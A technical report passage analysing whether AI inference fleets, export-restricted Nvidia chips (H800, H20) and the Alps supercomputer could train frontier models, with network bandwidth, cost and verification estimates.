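A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. During decode, it generates the answer token by token. Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode. Large operators therefore often give each stage its own GPUs, which lets them choose a suitable batch size for each and keeps long prompts from delaying other users' answers. This creates extra traffic because the KV cache must move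 from the prefill GPUs to the decode GPUs.

Operators of mixture-of-experts models also spread the experts over many GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts per layer, so an average expert receives one token in 32. Unless the operator pools requests from many users, each expert has too little work to keep a GPU busy. Spreading the experts also reduces the weights each GPU must read per step, which speeds up answers.

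Nvidia's 72-GPU racks suit this arrangement because a whole group of experts can share one scale-up network. SemiAnalysis reports that when DeepSeek released its V4 model, Nvidia and the developers of the serving software vLLM quickly provided a setup for GB200 NVL72 racks that runs prefill separately and spreads the experts across many GPUs. The same design works on older eight-GPU servers. In the SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025), twelve such servers each processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second.

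### DeepSeek's serving cluster

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) describes DeepSeek's own fleet in unusual detail. DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models from eight-GPU servers with H800s, a version of the H100 with slower scale-up links. A prefill unit had 4 servers, or 32 GPUs. A decode unit had 18 servers, or 144 GPUs, and each GPU held two of the routed experts in every layer plus a shared expert that all tokens use. An earlier design in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had 320 GPUs per decode unit. In training, DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over only 64 GPUs.

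Over 24 hours in February 2025, the fleet took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. It used 278 servers at peak and about 227 on average. At the reported speeds of 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second per server, an average of about 95 servers were doing prefill and 131 were decoding.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the network. Each server has eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand links, one per GPU, in a two-tier fat tree, and another 400-gigabit link to a separate storage network. Serving uses a good part of this bandwidth. By the paper's formula, each generated token causes about 190 KB of expert traffic per layer, or 11 MB over 58 expert layers. At 1,850 tokens per second, a decode GPU therefore sends about 21 GB per second, over five times the average rate of the gradient exchange in the 671-billion-parameter example (3.7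 GB per second). Prefill GPUs also pass on their KV caches, which adds about 0.65 GB per second for each GPU at 70 KB per token.

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its serving fleet used the same kind of network and had 2,224 H800s at its daily peak. The fleet was also a complete training cluster for a model of V3's class, even though a declaration that its servers were for inference would have been accurate for most of the day.

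### Why mixture-of-experts models need fast links

Serving doesn't always need such a network. In *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) split a million-token prompt for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, across 128 H100s in 16 servers and processed it in 77 seconds. Processing long prompts scaled about equally well over RDMA, which copies data directly between two machines' memories, and over TCP, the ordinary internet protocol.

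GPUs serving a mixture-of-experts model have to exchange tokens at every expert layer before any user gets the next token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time, communication over 400-gigabit links limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB per second that each GPU has inside an NVL72 rack, the limit would be about 1,200. These are theoretical maximums, and DeepSeek's real service averaged 20 to 22 tokens per second.

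Faster links stop helping once communication can finish while the GPUs are computing. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, modeled DeepSeek-V3 on 64 GPUs of the H100 generation. When the service could take more than 60 milliseconds per token, 150 GB per second per GPU gave nearly the same throughput as the usual 450. In most of their scenarios, 50 GB per second was too slow for communication to overlap fully with computation. In a worked example, *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) puts the required bandwidth at 117 to 235 GB per second. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that, for its own largest model, each gigabyte per second is enough to overlap the communication for 6.1 trillion operations per second. By that rule, a GB200 running at the 1,048 trillion operations per second that Nvidia reported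 for training would need about 170 GB per second.

All these figures exceed the 50 GB per second of a typical scale-out link but are far below the speed inside a rack, so operators have paid for larger scale-up networks. Once all the experts fit in one rack, serving sends little traffic over the scale-out network, and operators can spend less on it.

### How thin the networks are

Many GPU serving fleets do not have a thinner network yet. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026), an account of the serving system at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes eight 400-gigabit network cards as standard for current GPU servers. That is 400 gigabits per GPU, as in DeepSeek's servers and a standard GB200 rack. Xiaomi's engineers add that serving software has difficulty using the full bandwidth of these links and that the industry is calling for slower cards to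 cut costs.

Some GPU servers have thinner networks. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyzes a DeepSeek-type model on two servers, each with eight GPUs and four 200-gigabit links, or 100 gigabits per GPU. Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud with one 100-gigabit Ethernet link for every two A100 GPUs and no RDMA. These are small test systems, and public data on large fleets is too sparse to show how common such networks are.

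The largest saving comes from omitting a whole network. Training clusters often have two networks. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) covers Meta clusters where a front-end Ethernet network carries storage and control traffic, and a separate back-end InfiniBand network carries gradients. A serving fleet can omit the back-end network if each model replica fits inside one server or rack. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a 400-gigabit network costs $4,390 per GPU with two tiers of switches and $7,500 with three. At the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, those amounts equal about three to five months' rent for the GPU.

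The front-end network remains, and it can be fast. DeepSeek's storage link alone would provide 50 gigabits per second for each of the eight GPUs in a server, the same as in the Azure machines.

### The 671-billion-parameter example at fleet speeds

In the example, each replica fills one 72-GPU rack, and each GPU sends 37 GB of gradients per step. The table shows how much longer a step takes than the computation alone. As before, "full overlap" means that the all-reduce runs throughout the backward pass, and step times with real software would fall between the two columns. The 10-second step represents a mid-sized run, and the 2.3-second step represents one on 100,000 GPUs.

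| Network per GPU | All-reduce | 10 s step, no overlap | 10 s step, full overlap | 2.3 s step, no overlap | 2.3 s step, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.75 s | 1.07 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 Gb/s | 3 s | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 50 Gb/s | 6 s | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 Gb/s | 30 s | 4.0 | 3.3 | 14 | 13 |

At 100 gigabits per second, a mid-sized run can overlap the whole exchange with computation, so the exchange adds no time. A cluster of 50,000 GPUs, where the batch limit allows steps of about 4.7 seconds, can only just do the same. Without overlap, that cluster would take 1.6 times as long. Even a front-end network at 50 gigabits could support a mid-sized run with little slowdown. At 10 gigabits, overlap saves less than a fifth of the time because there is too little computation to overlap with the exchange.

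If goodput were 80% instead of 90%, each of these factors would rise by an eighth, so the efficiency penalty for a mid-sized run at 100 gigabits would be between 1.1 and 1.5.

### Replicas that do not fit in one rack

The table assumes that expert traffic never leaves the rack. In a fleet of eight-GPU servers, that traffic has to leave the rack, because the training state takes 10.7 TB and a server with 80 GB per GPU has only 0.64 TB of memory.

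DeepSeek trained V3 on such servers and took several measures to reduce and hide the traffic. It limited each token's experts to at most four servers. A token crosses the InfiniBand network once per server, and faster links inside the server carry it to the right GPUs. Tokens travel to their experts in an 8-bit format and the results return in 16 bits, both while the GPUs work on another part of the batch. Based on the model's dimensions, each GPU sends up to about 270 GB of expert traffic in a 19.9-second step. At 400 gigabits per second, that takes 5.4 seconds, which leaves ample time to overlap the transfers with computation. At 100 gigabits per second, it would take about 21 seconds, and the step would become 1.1 to 2.1 times as long. At 10 gigabits per second, the step would become 11 or 12 times as long.

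Faster chips make this worse. A GB200 reaches 4,700 tokens per second on this model, so the same routing would produce about 41 GB of traffic per second, more than three times what a 100-gigabit link can carry. A thin network therefore limits fleets of recent eight-GPU servers much more than fleets of 72-GPU racks, even if both have the same bandwidth between machines.

A rack that can serve a model may also be too small to train it. In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the security company Lucid Computing treats one GB200 rack, with 13.5 TB of GPU memory, as a serving pod for a frontier model with 6 trillion parameters, 400 billion of them active. The parameter counts are guesses from an analysis that the company had an AI model generate. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 6 TB, which leaves room for users' caches. The training state, at 16 bytes per parameter, would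 take up 96 TB and require eight racks.

The thinner network's effect on training depends on how engineers divide the model. If they split each layer's experts between racks, the expert traffic crosses the scale-out network. For the 671-billion-parameter model, splitting the experts evenly between two racks would send about 0.6 TB per GPU outside the rack for every 10 seconds of computation. The transfer would take about 12 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and about 50 seconds at 100.

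The better choice is pipeline parallelism, with each rack holding all the experts for an eighth of the layers, so that only activations pass between racks. At the GB200's usual training speed, eight racks would train the 6-trillion-parameter model on about 250,000 tokens per second. If the model has the same width as Llama 3 405B (16,384), traffic between racks would average about 2 gigabits per second per GPU, which even a 10-gigabit network could carry. With eight stages and the batch split into 64 pieces, the pipeline's idle time would be 11% of its working time. DeepSeek lost a similar share when training V3, about 2 seconds of each 19.9-second step.

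Each GPU would send about 42 GB of gradients per step, only slightly more than in the smaller example, because more GPUs share the gradients. But the model needs almost eleven times as much arithmetic per token, so the largest useful batch would take about 25 seconds on 100,000 GPUs instead of 2.3. At 100 gigabits per second, the all-reduce would take 3.3 seconds and lengthen the step by at most 13%. A fleet with fast racks and a thin network between them could therefore be better suited to pretraining a very large model than a smaller one, as long as its software can run the pipeline.

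### Moving GPUs between serving and training

DeepSeek runs inference on all its servers during the day, when demand is high, and assigns some of them to research and training at night, when demand falls. In the 24 hours it reported, peak use exceeded average use by about 51 servers, equivalent to 410 GPUs around the clock.

DeepSeek doesn't specify what kind of training these servers do, but their capacity is substantial. The V3 training cluster processed 273 billion tokens per day on 2,048 GPUs, so it needed about 54 days for the model's 14.8 trillion tokens. At the same speed per GPU, the capacity released at night would process that many tokens in about nine months, and the full serving fleet would take 50 days. Stopping every morning would lose little time, since a ten-minute restart is 2% of an eight-hour night.

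Other evidence shows that companies use the same hardware for different purposes, but not how often they switch it between them. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer share their GPUs for trading, inference, training and research. It also says that AI labs and large cloud companies generally have many more GPUs for research and other training than they use for any single run. Xiaomi built its distributed storage system, GCache, for training and later adapted it for serving. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs both inference and training over RDMA networks, according to *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026).

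An inspector who visited DeepSeek's data center by day would find the servers answering users' questions, as declared. The same cables and switches carry training traffic at night, so to notice the change, a verifier would need continuous data on what the machines are doing.

### What conversion involves

An operator can convert a fleet like DeepSeek's to training by changing its software. The operator drains requests from the servers, loads a training program and connects to the training data. Text takes up little space, about 60 TB for 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each.

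Storage is unlikely to limit training on a well-equipped fleet, because serving now needs fast storage too. DeepSeek retrieved the KV cache for 56% of its input tokens from disk instead of recomputing it. Its storage links carry up to 50 GB per second per server. At that rate, nine servers (72 GPUs) could send the example's 8 TB checkpoint in about 18 seconds, if the storage system could accept it that fast.

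Fleets that use TCP need more work because TCP is slower than RDMA. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that in all-reduces across 1,024 GPUs, large messages reached about 6 GB per second over TCP and 20 to 30 GB per second with a form of RDMA that moves data straight from the GPU to the network card. TCP copies the data through the computer's main processor, so the data crosses the same internal link twice. If TCP slowed the 100-gigabit fleet in the example by a factor of three to five, its 3-second all-reduce would take 9 to 15 seconds.

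Switching to RDMA takes engineering as well as suitable network cards. ByteDance deployed it in tens of data-center clusters over more than two years, while those clusters supported services such as TikTok. With new hardware alone, congestion made the network pause for 1 second in every 30, and ByteDance had to change its software to remove the pauses. A developer converting one cluster with existing tools would presumably need much less time, but the time ByteDance took, despite its size, suggests the work is not trivial.

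Adding a missing back-end network means installing a lot of hardware. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a two-tier network for 16,384 GPUs costs $72 million and needs 768 switches and 16,384 links between them, plus a cable and a network card for every GPU. At 65,536 GPUs, a three-tier network costs $491 million and needs 5,120 switches and 131,072 links between them. Inspectors could notice deliveries and cabling on this scale even without seeing the software.

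An operator with fast racks might keep its slower network for a single training run, because replacing it would cost more than it would save. A three-tier network for 50,000 GPUs would cost about $375 million, at $7,500 per GPU. A run that takes 75 days on a purpose-built cluster of that size uses 90 million GPU-hours, or $180 million at $2 per hour. Even if communication didn't overlap with computation at all, upgrading from 100 to 400 gigabits per second would reduce the slowdown only from a factor of about 1.6 to 1.2, which would save less than $90 million.

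## Nvidia's H800 and H20: chips weakened by export rules

Since 2022, the United States has limited which AI chips companies may sell to China. Nvidia responded with weaker versions of the H100, the GPU on which Meta trained Llama 3. The H800 matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has slower links between GPUs. The H20 has full-speed links and more memory but only about a seventh of the arithmetic speed. DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s, and there is some evidence of pretraining on H20s, so the two chips help to show how much slower links and slower arithmetic each hinder training.

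### The rules that shaped the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which writes export rules for the US Commerce Department, issued the first limits on October 7, 2022. It aimed to slow China's use of supercomputers and AI for military purposes, including weapons design, and set a presumption of denial for most license applications.

The chip limits took effect on October 21 and covered only chips that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value. The Bureau now calls this score total processing performance. The second threshold, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), was a combined data rate of 600 GB per second to and from other chips, not counting memory. The H100 exceeds both, with a score of about 15,800 and a data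 rate of 900 GB per second over NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up link.

Nvidia could therefore keep the chip's arithmetic speed if it slowed the links between GPUs, and it cut the H800's NVLink bandwidth to 400 GB per second. The threshold did not apply to the network between servers, so buyers could still connect H800 servers with the same network used for H100 servers.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the rule. The new version dropped the link threshold, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a license however slow its links were. The rule took effect on November 17, 2023, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023), but unlicensed sales of the H800 ended earlier. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that on October 23 the US government had made the license requirement effective immediately for the H800 and several other chips. The Bureau also introduced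 performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Export Compliance Daily lists the limits for a lower tier of controlled chips:

- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- a score of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H20 scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. If it uses the H100's 814-square-millimeter die, its density is about 2.9, which also keeps it out of the second group.

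The table compares the versions made for eight-GPU servers. The H100's compute comes from *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025), its memory and NVLink speed from *Heterogeneous Parallelism for Multimodal Large Language Model Training* (2026), and the H800's memory from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Most of the H20's figures come from *AReaL-Hex* (2025). The memory bandwidths of the H100 and H800 come from Nvidia's specifications.

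| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak dense BF16 compute (trillion operations/s) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| NVLink, both directions combined | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Total processing performance | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Chips needed to match one H100's peak compute | 1 | 1 | 6.7 |

The rules have changed several times since. In April 2025, Nvidia announced that H20 exports now needed US approval (Dataconomy, 2025). The US government agreed to grant licenses that July. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same compute and links as the H100 but 141 GB of memory. In January 2026, the Bureau replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The H20 remains relevant for serving. In July 2026, vLLM still listed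 eight 141 GB H20s as suitable hardware for Tencent's model Hy3.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented large training run on H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 GPUs. Extending the model to longer texts and post-training it brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That total excludes earlier research and test runs. Pretraining used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × active parameters × training tokens), roughly a twelfth of the compute used for Llama 3 405B.

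DeepSeek divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. With this arrangement, communication took about as long as computation, so doing one after the other would have roughly doubled the time per step. DeepSeek changed both the model and the software to avoid this.

DeepSeek first gave up tensor parallelism in training, which Zhao and colleagues describe as inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed. Each GPU then had to hold larger pieces of the model, so DeepSeek saved memory by recomputing some intermediate values and storing others in 8 bits. It also kept AdamW's records in 16 bits instead of 32, which reduced them from 8 bytes per parameter to 4.

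DeepSeek built its limit of four servers per token into the way the model chooses experts. Each of the eight servers holds 32 of a layer's 256 experts. The model scores every expert for each token, ranks the servers by the sum of their two best scores, and picks the token's eight experts from the top four servers. Zhao and colleagues calculate a saving of half compared with the worst case, in which a token goes to all eight servers. The average saving is probably smaller. If the model chose experts at random, a token would reach 5.3 servers on average, so a limit of four would save about a quarter.

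DeepSeek measured about 160 GB per second in each direction over NVLink within each server, 3.2 times the 50 GB per second of the InfiniBand network between servers. NVLink can therefore deliver each arriving token to 3.2 experts on average without delaying the next token. DeepSeek-V3 needs an average of only two per server when a token's eight experts are spread across four servers, so even the reduced NVLink had spare capacity.

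To hide the remaining traffic, DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe. It pairs the forward pass of one piece of the batch with the backward pass of another, so that a GPU can compute for one while the network moves tokens for the other. It also feeds pieces into the pipeline from both ends, which reduces idle time. With p stages, a standard schedule leaves each GPU idle for

(p − 1) × (F + B)

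where F and B are the times for one forward and one backward pass through a stage. DualPipe reduces this to

(p/2 − 1) × (P + B − 3W)

where P is the time for a paired forward and backward pass and W is the part of the backward pass that computes weight gradients. Suppose B is twice F, W equals F, and P is simply F + B. With 16 stages, idle time then falls from 45 times F to 14 times F. The price is a second copy of the parameters on the GPUs, which DeepSeek could afford because so many GPUs share the experts.

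Finally, DeepSeek did most matrix multiplications in FP8, which doubles the H800's theoretical speed compared with BF16. Using FP8 for the tokens sent to experts, though not for the results they return, also cuts expert traffic by a quarter. In tests on two smaller models, FP8 kept the training error within 0.25% of BF16's. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums to more precise units after every 128 values.

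### What the slower links cost

Zhao and colleagues report an MFU for DeepSeek-V3 of 43.7% when they count all the arithmetic in the attention layers, or 38.9% when they leave out the half that a language model doesn't need. Both figures use the BF16 peak, although most of the arithmetic ran in FP8. Measured against the FP8 peak, they would be about 22% and 19%, compared with Llama 3's 38% to 43%.

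In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Nvidia reports training DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on 1,024 H100s at 1,412 tokens per second per GPU. DeepSeek's H800s processed about 1,542 on the same model, or 9% more, despite having less than half the NVLink bandwidth. The slower links may still have slowed training, since DeepSeek tuned its software for one model on one cluster and might have gone faster still on H100s. But the comparison suggests that good software can affect training speed more than the export rule did.

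Of the H800's drawbacks, Zhao and colleagues describe the loss of processing power most clearly. The chip has 132 small processors called streaming multiprocessors. During training, up to 20 of them handled communication, including forwarding data between InfiniBand and NVLink, which left their matrix units idle. If faster links freed all 20, the GPU would have 18% more processors for arithmetic. If they also removed the pipeline's idle time, which took about a tenth of each step, training could run about 1.3 times as fast.

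That is an upper bound, because most of this overhead would remain if H100s replaced the H800s. H100 servers typically have the same InfiniBand speed, so their GPUs would still have to forward tokens, and the developer would still want to overlap communication with computation.

A dense model such as Llama 3 405B depends more on NVLink because of its tensor-parallel traffic. Each GPU sent about 240 GB of this traffic in a 6-second step, which takes 0.5 seconds at the H100's rated 450 GB per second in each direction and 1.2 seconds at the H800's 200 GB per second. If none of the transfer overlapped with computation, the step would take about 11% longer on the H800, or 14% longer if both chips reached only 80% of their rated link speed, as DeepSeek's H800s did.

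The H800's efficiency penalty relative to an H100 cluster with the same scale-out network is therefore probably between 1 and 1.15, and at most about 1.3 for a model like DeepSeek-V3. This estimate is uncertain because nobody has published a run with the same tuned software on both chips, and because DeepSeek's goodput is unknown. Its 2.664 million GPU-hours exactly equal 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by its stated 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, which suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from training speed and may have left out time lost to failures.

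The cluster was also small. Its network was designed to connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints". A larger cluster would put more strain on the network between servers, where the H800 is no weaker than the H100.

These results support the Bureau's decision to drop the link threshold. The Bureau justified the 2023 rule partly by arguing that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI, which DeepSeek-V3 later confirmed.

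### Why the H20 is expensive for training

Engineers can rearrange a model to send less data, but they can't raise a chip's peak arithmetic speed. FP8 doubles the theoretical speed of the H20, but it does the same for the H100 and H800, so the H20 is still slower by the same ratio. Training on H20s therefore takes more chips and electricity, or more time.

A developer who repeated DeepSeek-V3's pretraining on H20s, using the same share of the chips' peak compute, would need 6.7 times as many GPU-hours, or about 17.8 million. Finishing in the same 54 days would take about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s. Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts and the H800 at 700, so the GPUs alone would draw about 5.5 megawatts instead of 1.4. At the rental prices Yan and colleagues use, $1.85 per hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800, the cost would rise from $14 million to $33 million.

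None of this counts toward the efficiency penalty, which compares identical chips. The H20's penalty could be close to 1, since it has the H100's NVLink speed but does arithmetic far more slowly and so needs less data to keep it busy. But using more chips creates losses of its own. Yan and colleagues compared training on H20s with training on a version of the H800 rated at 756 trillion operations per second, about five times the H20's peak. Training cost 3.12 times as much per token on the H20s. Given the rental prices, this means one H800 did the work of about nine H20s, a gap 1.7 times larger than the chips' peak speeds imply. These were reinforcement learning runs on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and a frontier model might divide more efficiently over many chips.

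Failures would also become more frequent. Matching the 16,384 H100s used for Llama 3 would take about 110,000 H20s. If H20s failed at the same rate per GPU-hour as the H100s, unplanned interruptions would come every 28 minutes instead of every three hours. With a ten-minute restart each time, lost time would rise from about 5% to 36%. Meta's method of dropping only the faulty replica would recover some of that time.

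A verifier who relies on peak compute can also overestimate a chip's training speed. *H2* (2025) compares four unnamed AI chips by training a 100-billion-parameter model on 256 of each. The chip with the highest peak compute processed 99.5 tokens per second because memory and communication limited it, while the fastest chip processed 143.7. The H20 has plenty of memory and link bandwidth for its compute, so these limits are less likely to make a verifier overestimate its training speed.

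### Why the H20 is good at serving

The H20's fast memory suits decode, in which a GPU rereads the weights for each batch of tokens it generates together. In BF16, each weight takes 2 bytes and needs two operations per token. An H20 can do 37 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so memory limits its speed until it applies each weight it reads to about 37 tokens. For an H100, the threshold is about 295 tokens. Below 37 tokens, more arithmetic speed would not help the H20, and its faster memory should make it about 20% faster than an H100. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert receives one token in 32 on average, so a batch needs about 1,200 tokens before each expert receives 37.

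Yan and colleagues found that generating text cost 2.72 times as much per token on H800s as on H20s. An H20 rented for roughly a third of the price of an H800, which implies that it generated about 95% as many tokens. The H20 is much less suited to prefill.

The H20's larger memory is another advantage. Eight H20s have 768 GB, enough for DeepSeek-R1's 671 GB of weights at one byte each, while eight H100s have only 640 GB. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for serving R1 on the 96 GB H20 that aims for the response times of high-end GPUs at lower cost. A declaration that a fleet of H20s is for inference is therefore economically plausible, although the chips can also train models.

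### Evidence of pretraining on H20s

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes the most direct claim, that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. It cites the project's README file, which reportedly names the chip, and released scripts that set up training on eight-GPU servers connected by InfiniBand. Tencent released the model in November 2024. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) reports that the model has 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 7 trillion tokens.

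The scripts are weak evidence of pretraining, because a copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms describes the training code as a way for other developers to fine-tune the finished model. Gupta and colleagues also give no chip count or GPU-hours. They say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak BF16 compute is 15% of the H100's.

Still, the run would have been feasible on H20s. It needed about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which at 40% MFU would have taken 10 million H20-hours, or about six weeks on 10,000 chips. On H100s, it would have taken 1.5 million chip-hours.

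*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) gives costs for a similar project at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, which pretrained Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens using five types of accelerator. The model has 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. Ant doesn't name the chips, but "device E" performs 147 trillion operations per second, has 96 GB of memory and supports FP8, which matches the H20. "Device D" matches the H100 or H800. Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million RMB on device D and 5.08 million on "a lower-specification hardware system", 20% less.

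"Device A" is a more likely source of that saving than device E, the H20-like chip. Device A has 370 trillion operations per second and 64 GB of memory, and at Ant's hourly prices it costs about a third less than device D for the same peak compute. Device E costs 38% more than device D on the same measure, so it would need about 1.7 times device D's MFU to be 20% cheaper. When Ant moved training between chips, it also had to deal with operations that were missing or behaved differently on some of them, and with small rounding differences that could build up over a long run.

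## The Alps supercomputer and the Apertus model

An operator might also declare that a cluster is for scientific research rather than inference. Many public supercomputers contain the same Nvidia chips that AI developers use, but many scientists share each machine, and its network, storage and job schedule have to suit simulations. In 2025, Swiss researchers used one of these machines, Alps, to pretrain Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. This is the best-documented case of its kind. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the model and its training. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes what it took to keep the run going.

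### The machine

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre runs Alps. The main part of the machine has 10,752 GH200 chips in 2,688 servers, called nodes, with four chips each. Each GH200 combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, and the two share one memory system. Direct links connect the four GPUs in a node. A dragonfly network called Slingshot-11 connects the nodes and gives each GPU 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second, half the bandwidth per GPU in Meta's Llama 3 cluster.

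Alps compares better with the Llama 3 network over longer distances. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports that each Alps switch has 16 ports for GPUs and 17 for links to other groups of switches. If all those ports are in use, a group can send data out as fast as its GPUs can produce it. Blocks in the Llama 3 network could send data to each other at only a seventh of the rate their GPUs could produce it. As in any dragonfly network, traffic between two particular groups on Alps can still cause congestion.

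All users share the main storage, which consists of 100 petabytes of hard disks and a few petabytes of flash memory, both running the Lustre file system. But the center's software divides Alps into separate platforms for traditional simulations, weather and climate, and machine learning. Staff move a node from one platform to another by changing its label and triggering a reconfiguration. The machine-learning partition had about 1,500 nodes (6,000 GPUs) during the Apertus run, and the center temporarily enlarged it to meet release deadlines. A declaration that covered only the climate partition would therefore reveal little about how many GPUs the operator could use for training a week later.

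### The training run

Apertus, like Llama 3, is a dense model. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations by the developers' count, a little over a sixth of the number used to train Llama 3 405B. The team started on 2,048 GPUs and doubled both the number of GPUs and the batch size after 4.4 trillion tokens. On 4,096 GPUs, each step processed 16.8 million tokens in about 5.7 seconds, or 723 tokens per second per GPU. The run lasted about three months and used over 6 million GPU-hours. At the same speed per GPU, the whole of Alps would need at least four months to perform as many operations as Llama 3 405B's training took.

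The MFU follows from the speed:

6 × 70 billion × 723 ≈ 304 trillion operations per second

That is 31% of the GH200's BF16 peak of 989 trillion. The developers also count attention calculations, which the formula leaves out, and including them would raise the figure to 33%. Llama 3's MFU was 38% to 43%.

A scaling test helps explain why Apertus had a lower MFU than Llama 3. The team kept the batch at 16.8 million tokens and trained on between 32 and 4,096 GPUs. At the largest size, each GPU ran at 80% of its speed at the smallest. This implies about 900 tokens per second per GPU on 32 GPUs, or an MFU of 38%. Even on those eight nodes, where the network hardly matters, Apertus's MFU was no higher than Llama 3's lowest. The rest of the gap appeared as the job grew. Some of that loss would occur on any machine, because the batch did not grow with the number of GPUs. Llama 3's MFU fell for the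 same reason.

The network's bandwidth explains little of it. If each replica occupied 32 GPUs, as in a later stage of the run, each GPU held about 4.4 GB of gradients in BF16 and sent 8.8 GB per step. At 25 GB per second, this takes 0.35 seconds, or 6% of the step, even if none of it overlaps with computation. Gradients in a 32-bit format would take twice as long. Coles and colleagues found that the main problem was the many small transfers the software was sending, each with a fixed delay. Combining them into fewer, larger ones made training faster.

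Several differences besides the network could explain why Apertus was slower than Llama 3. Its layers are half as wide as those of Llama 3 405B, so its matrix multiplications are smaller and harder to run efficiently. It uses a new activation function, xIELU, for which the center's engineers had to write their own GPU code. The center also limits each GH200 to 660 watts for the GPU, processor and memory together, while Nvidia rates the H800 at 700 watts for the GPU alone. Finally, this was the first run of its size on Alps, and the team had far less experience than Meta's.

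Other runs on public machines support this. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports 320 to 395 trillion operations per second per GPU, including attention, for small models trained on hundreds of GPUs at Germany's JUPITER supercomputer and its prototype. Apertus reached about 325 trillion by the same count on 4,096 GPUs. But *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports an MFU of only 19% to 21% for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on H100s at Spain's MareNostrum 5. These machines have similar chips, so the wide spread suggests that the model and software affect efficiency at least as much as the machine does.

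MFU also doesn't capture some of the gains from Apertus's unusual design. In a test at 3 billion parameters, a model with the new activation function, a new optimizer and other changes needed 30% to 40% fewer tokens than a standard model to reach the same training error. That saving could outweigh the whole gap in MFU.

Goodput is harder to estimate. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, the run would have taken about 76 days without interruptions, first on 2,048 GPUs and then on 4,096. It took roughly three months, so goodput was probably a little over 80%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run on 4,096 GPUs would take 90 days including overheads, compared with 59 days at full speed, which implies a goodput of only 65%. Relative to a reference of 40% MFU and 90% goodput, the efficiency penalty is between 1.4 and 1.8. Part of that penalty is due to the model and to the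 team's inexperience, so the penalty due to the machine is probably lower.

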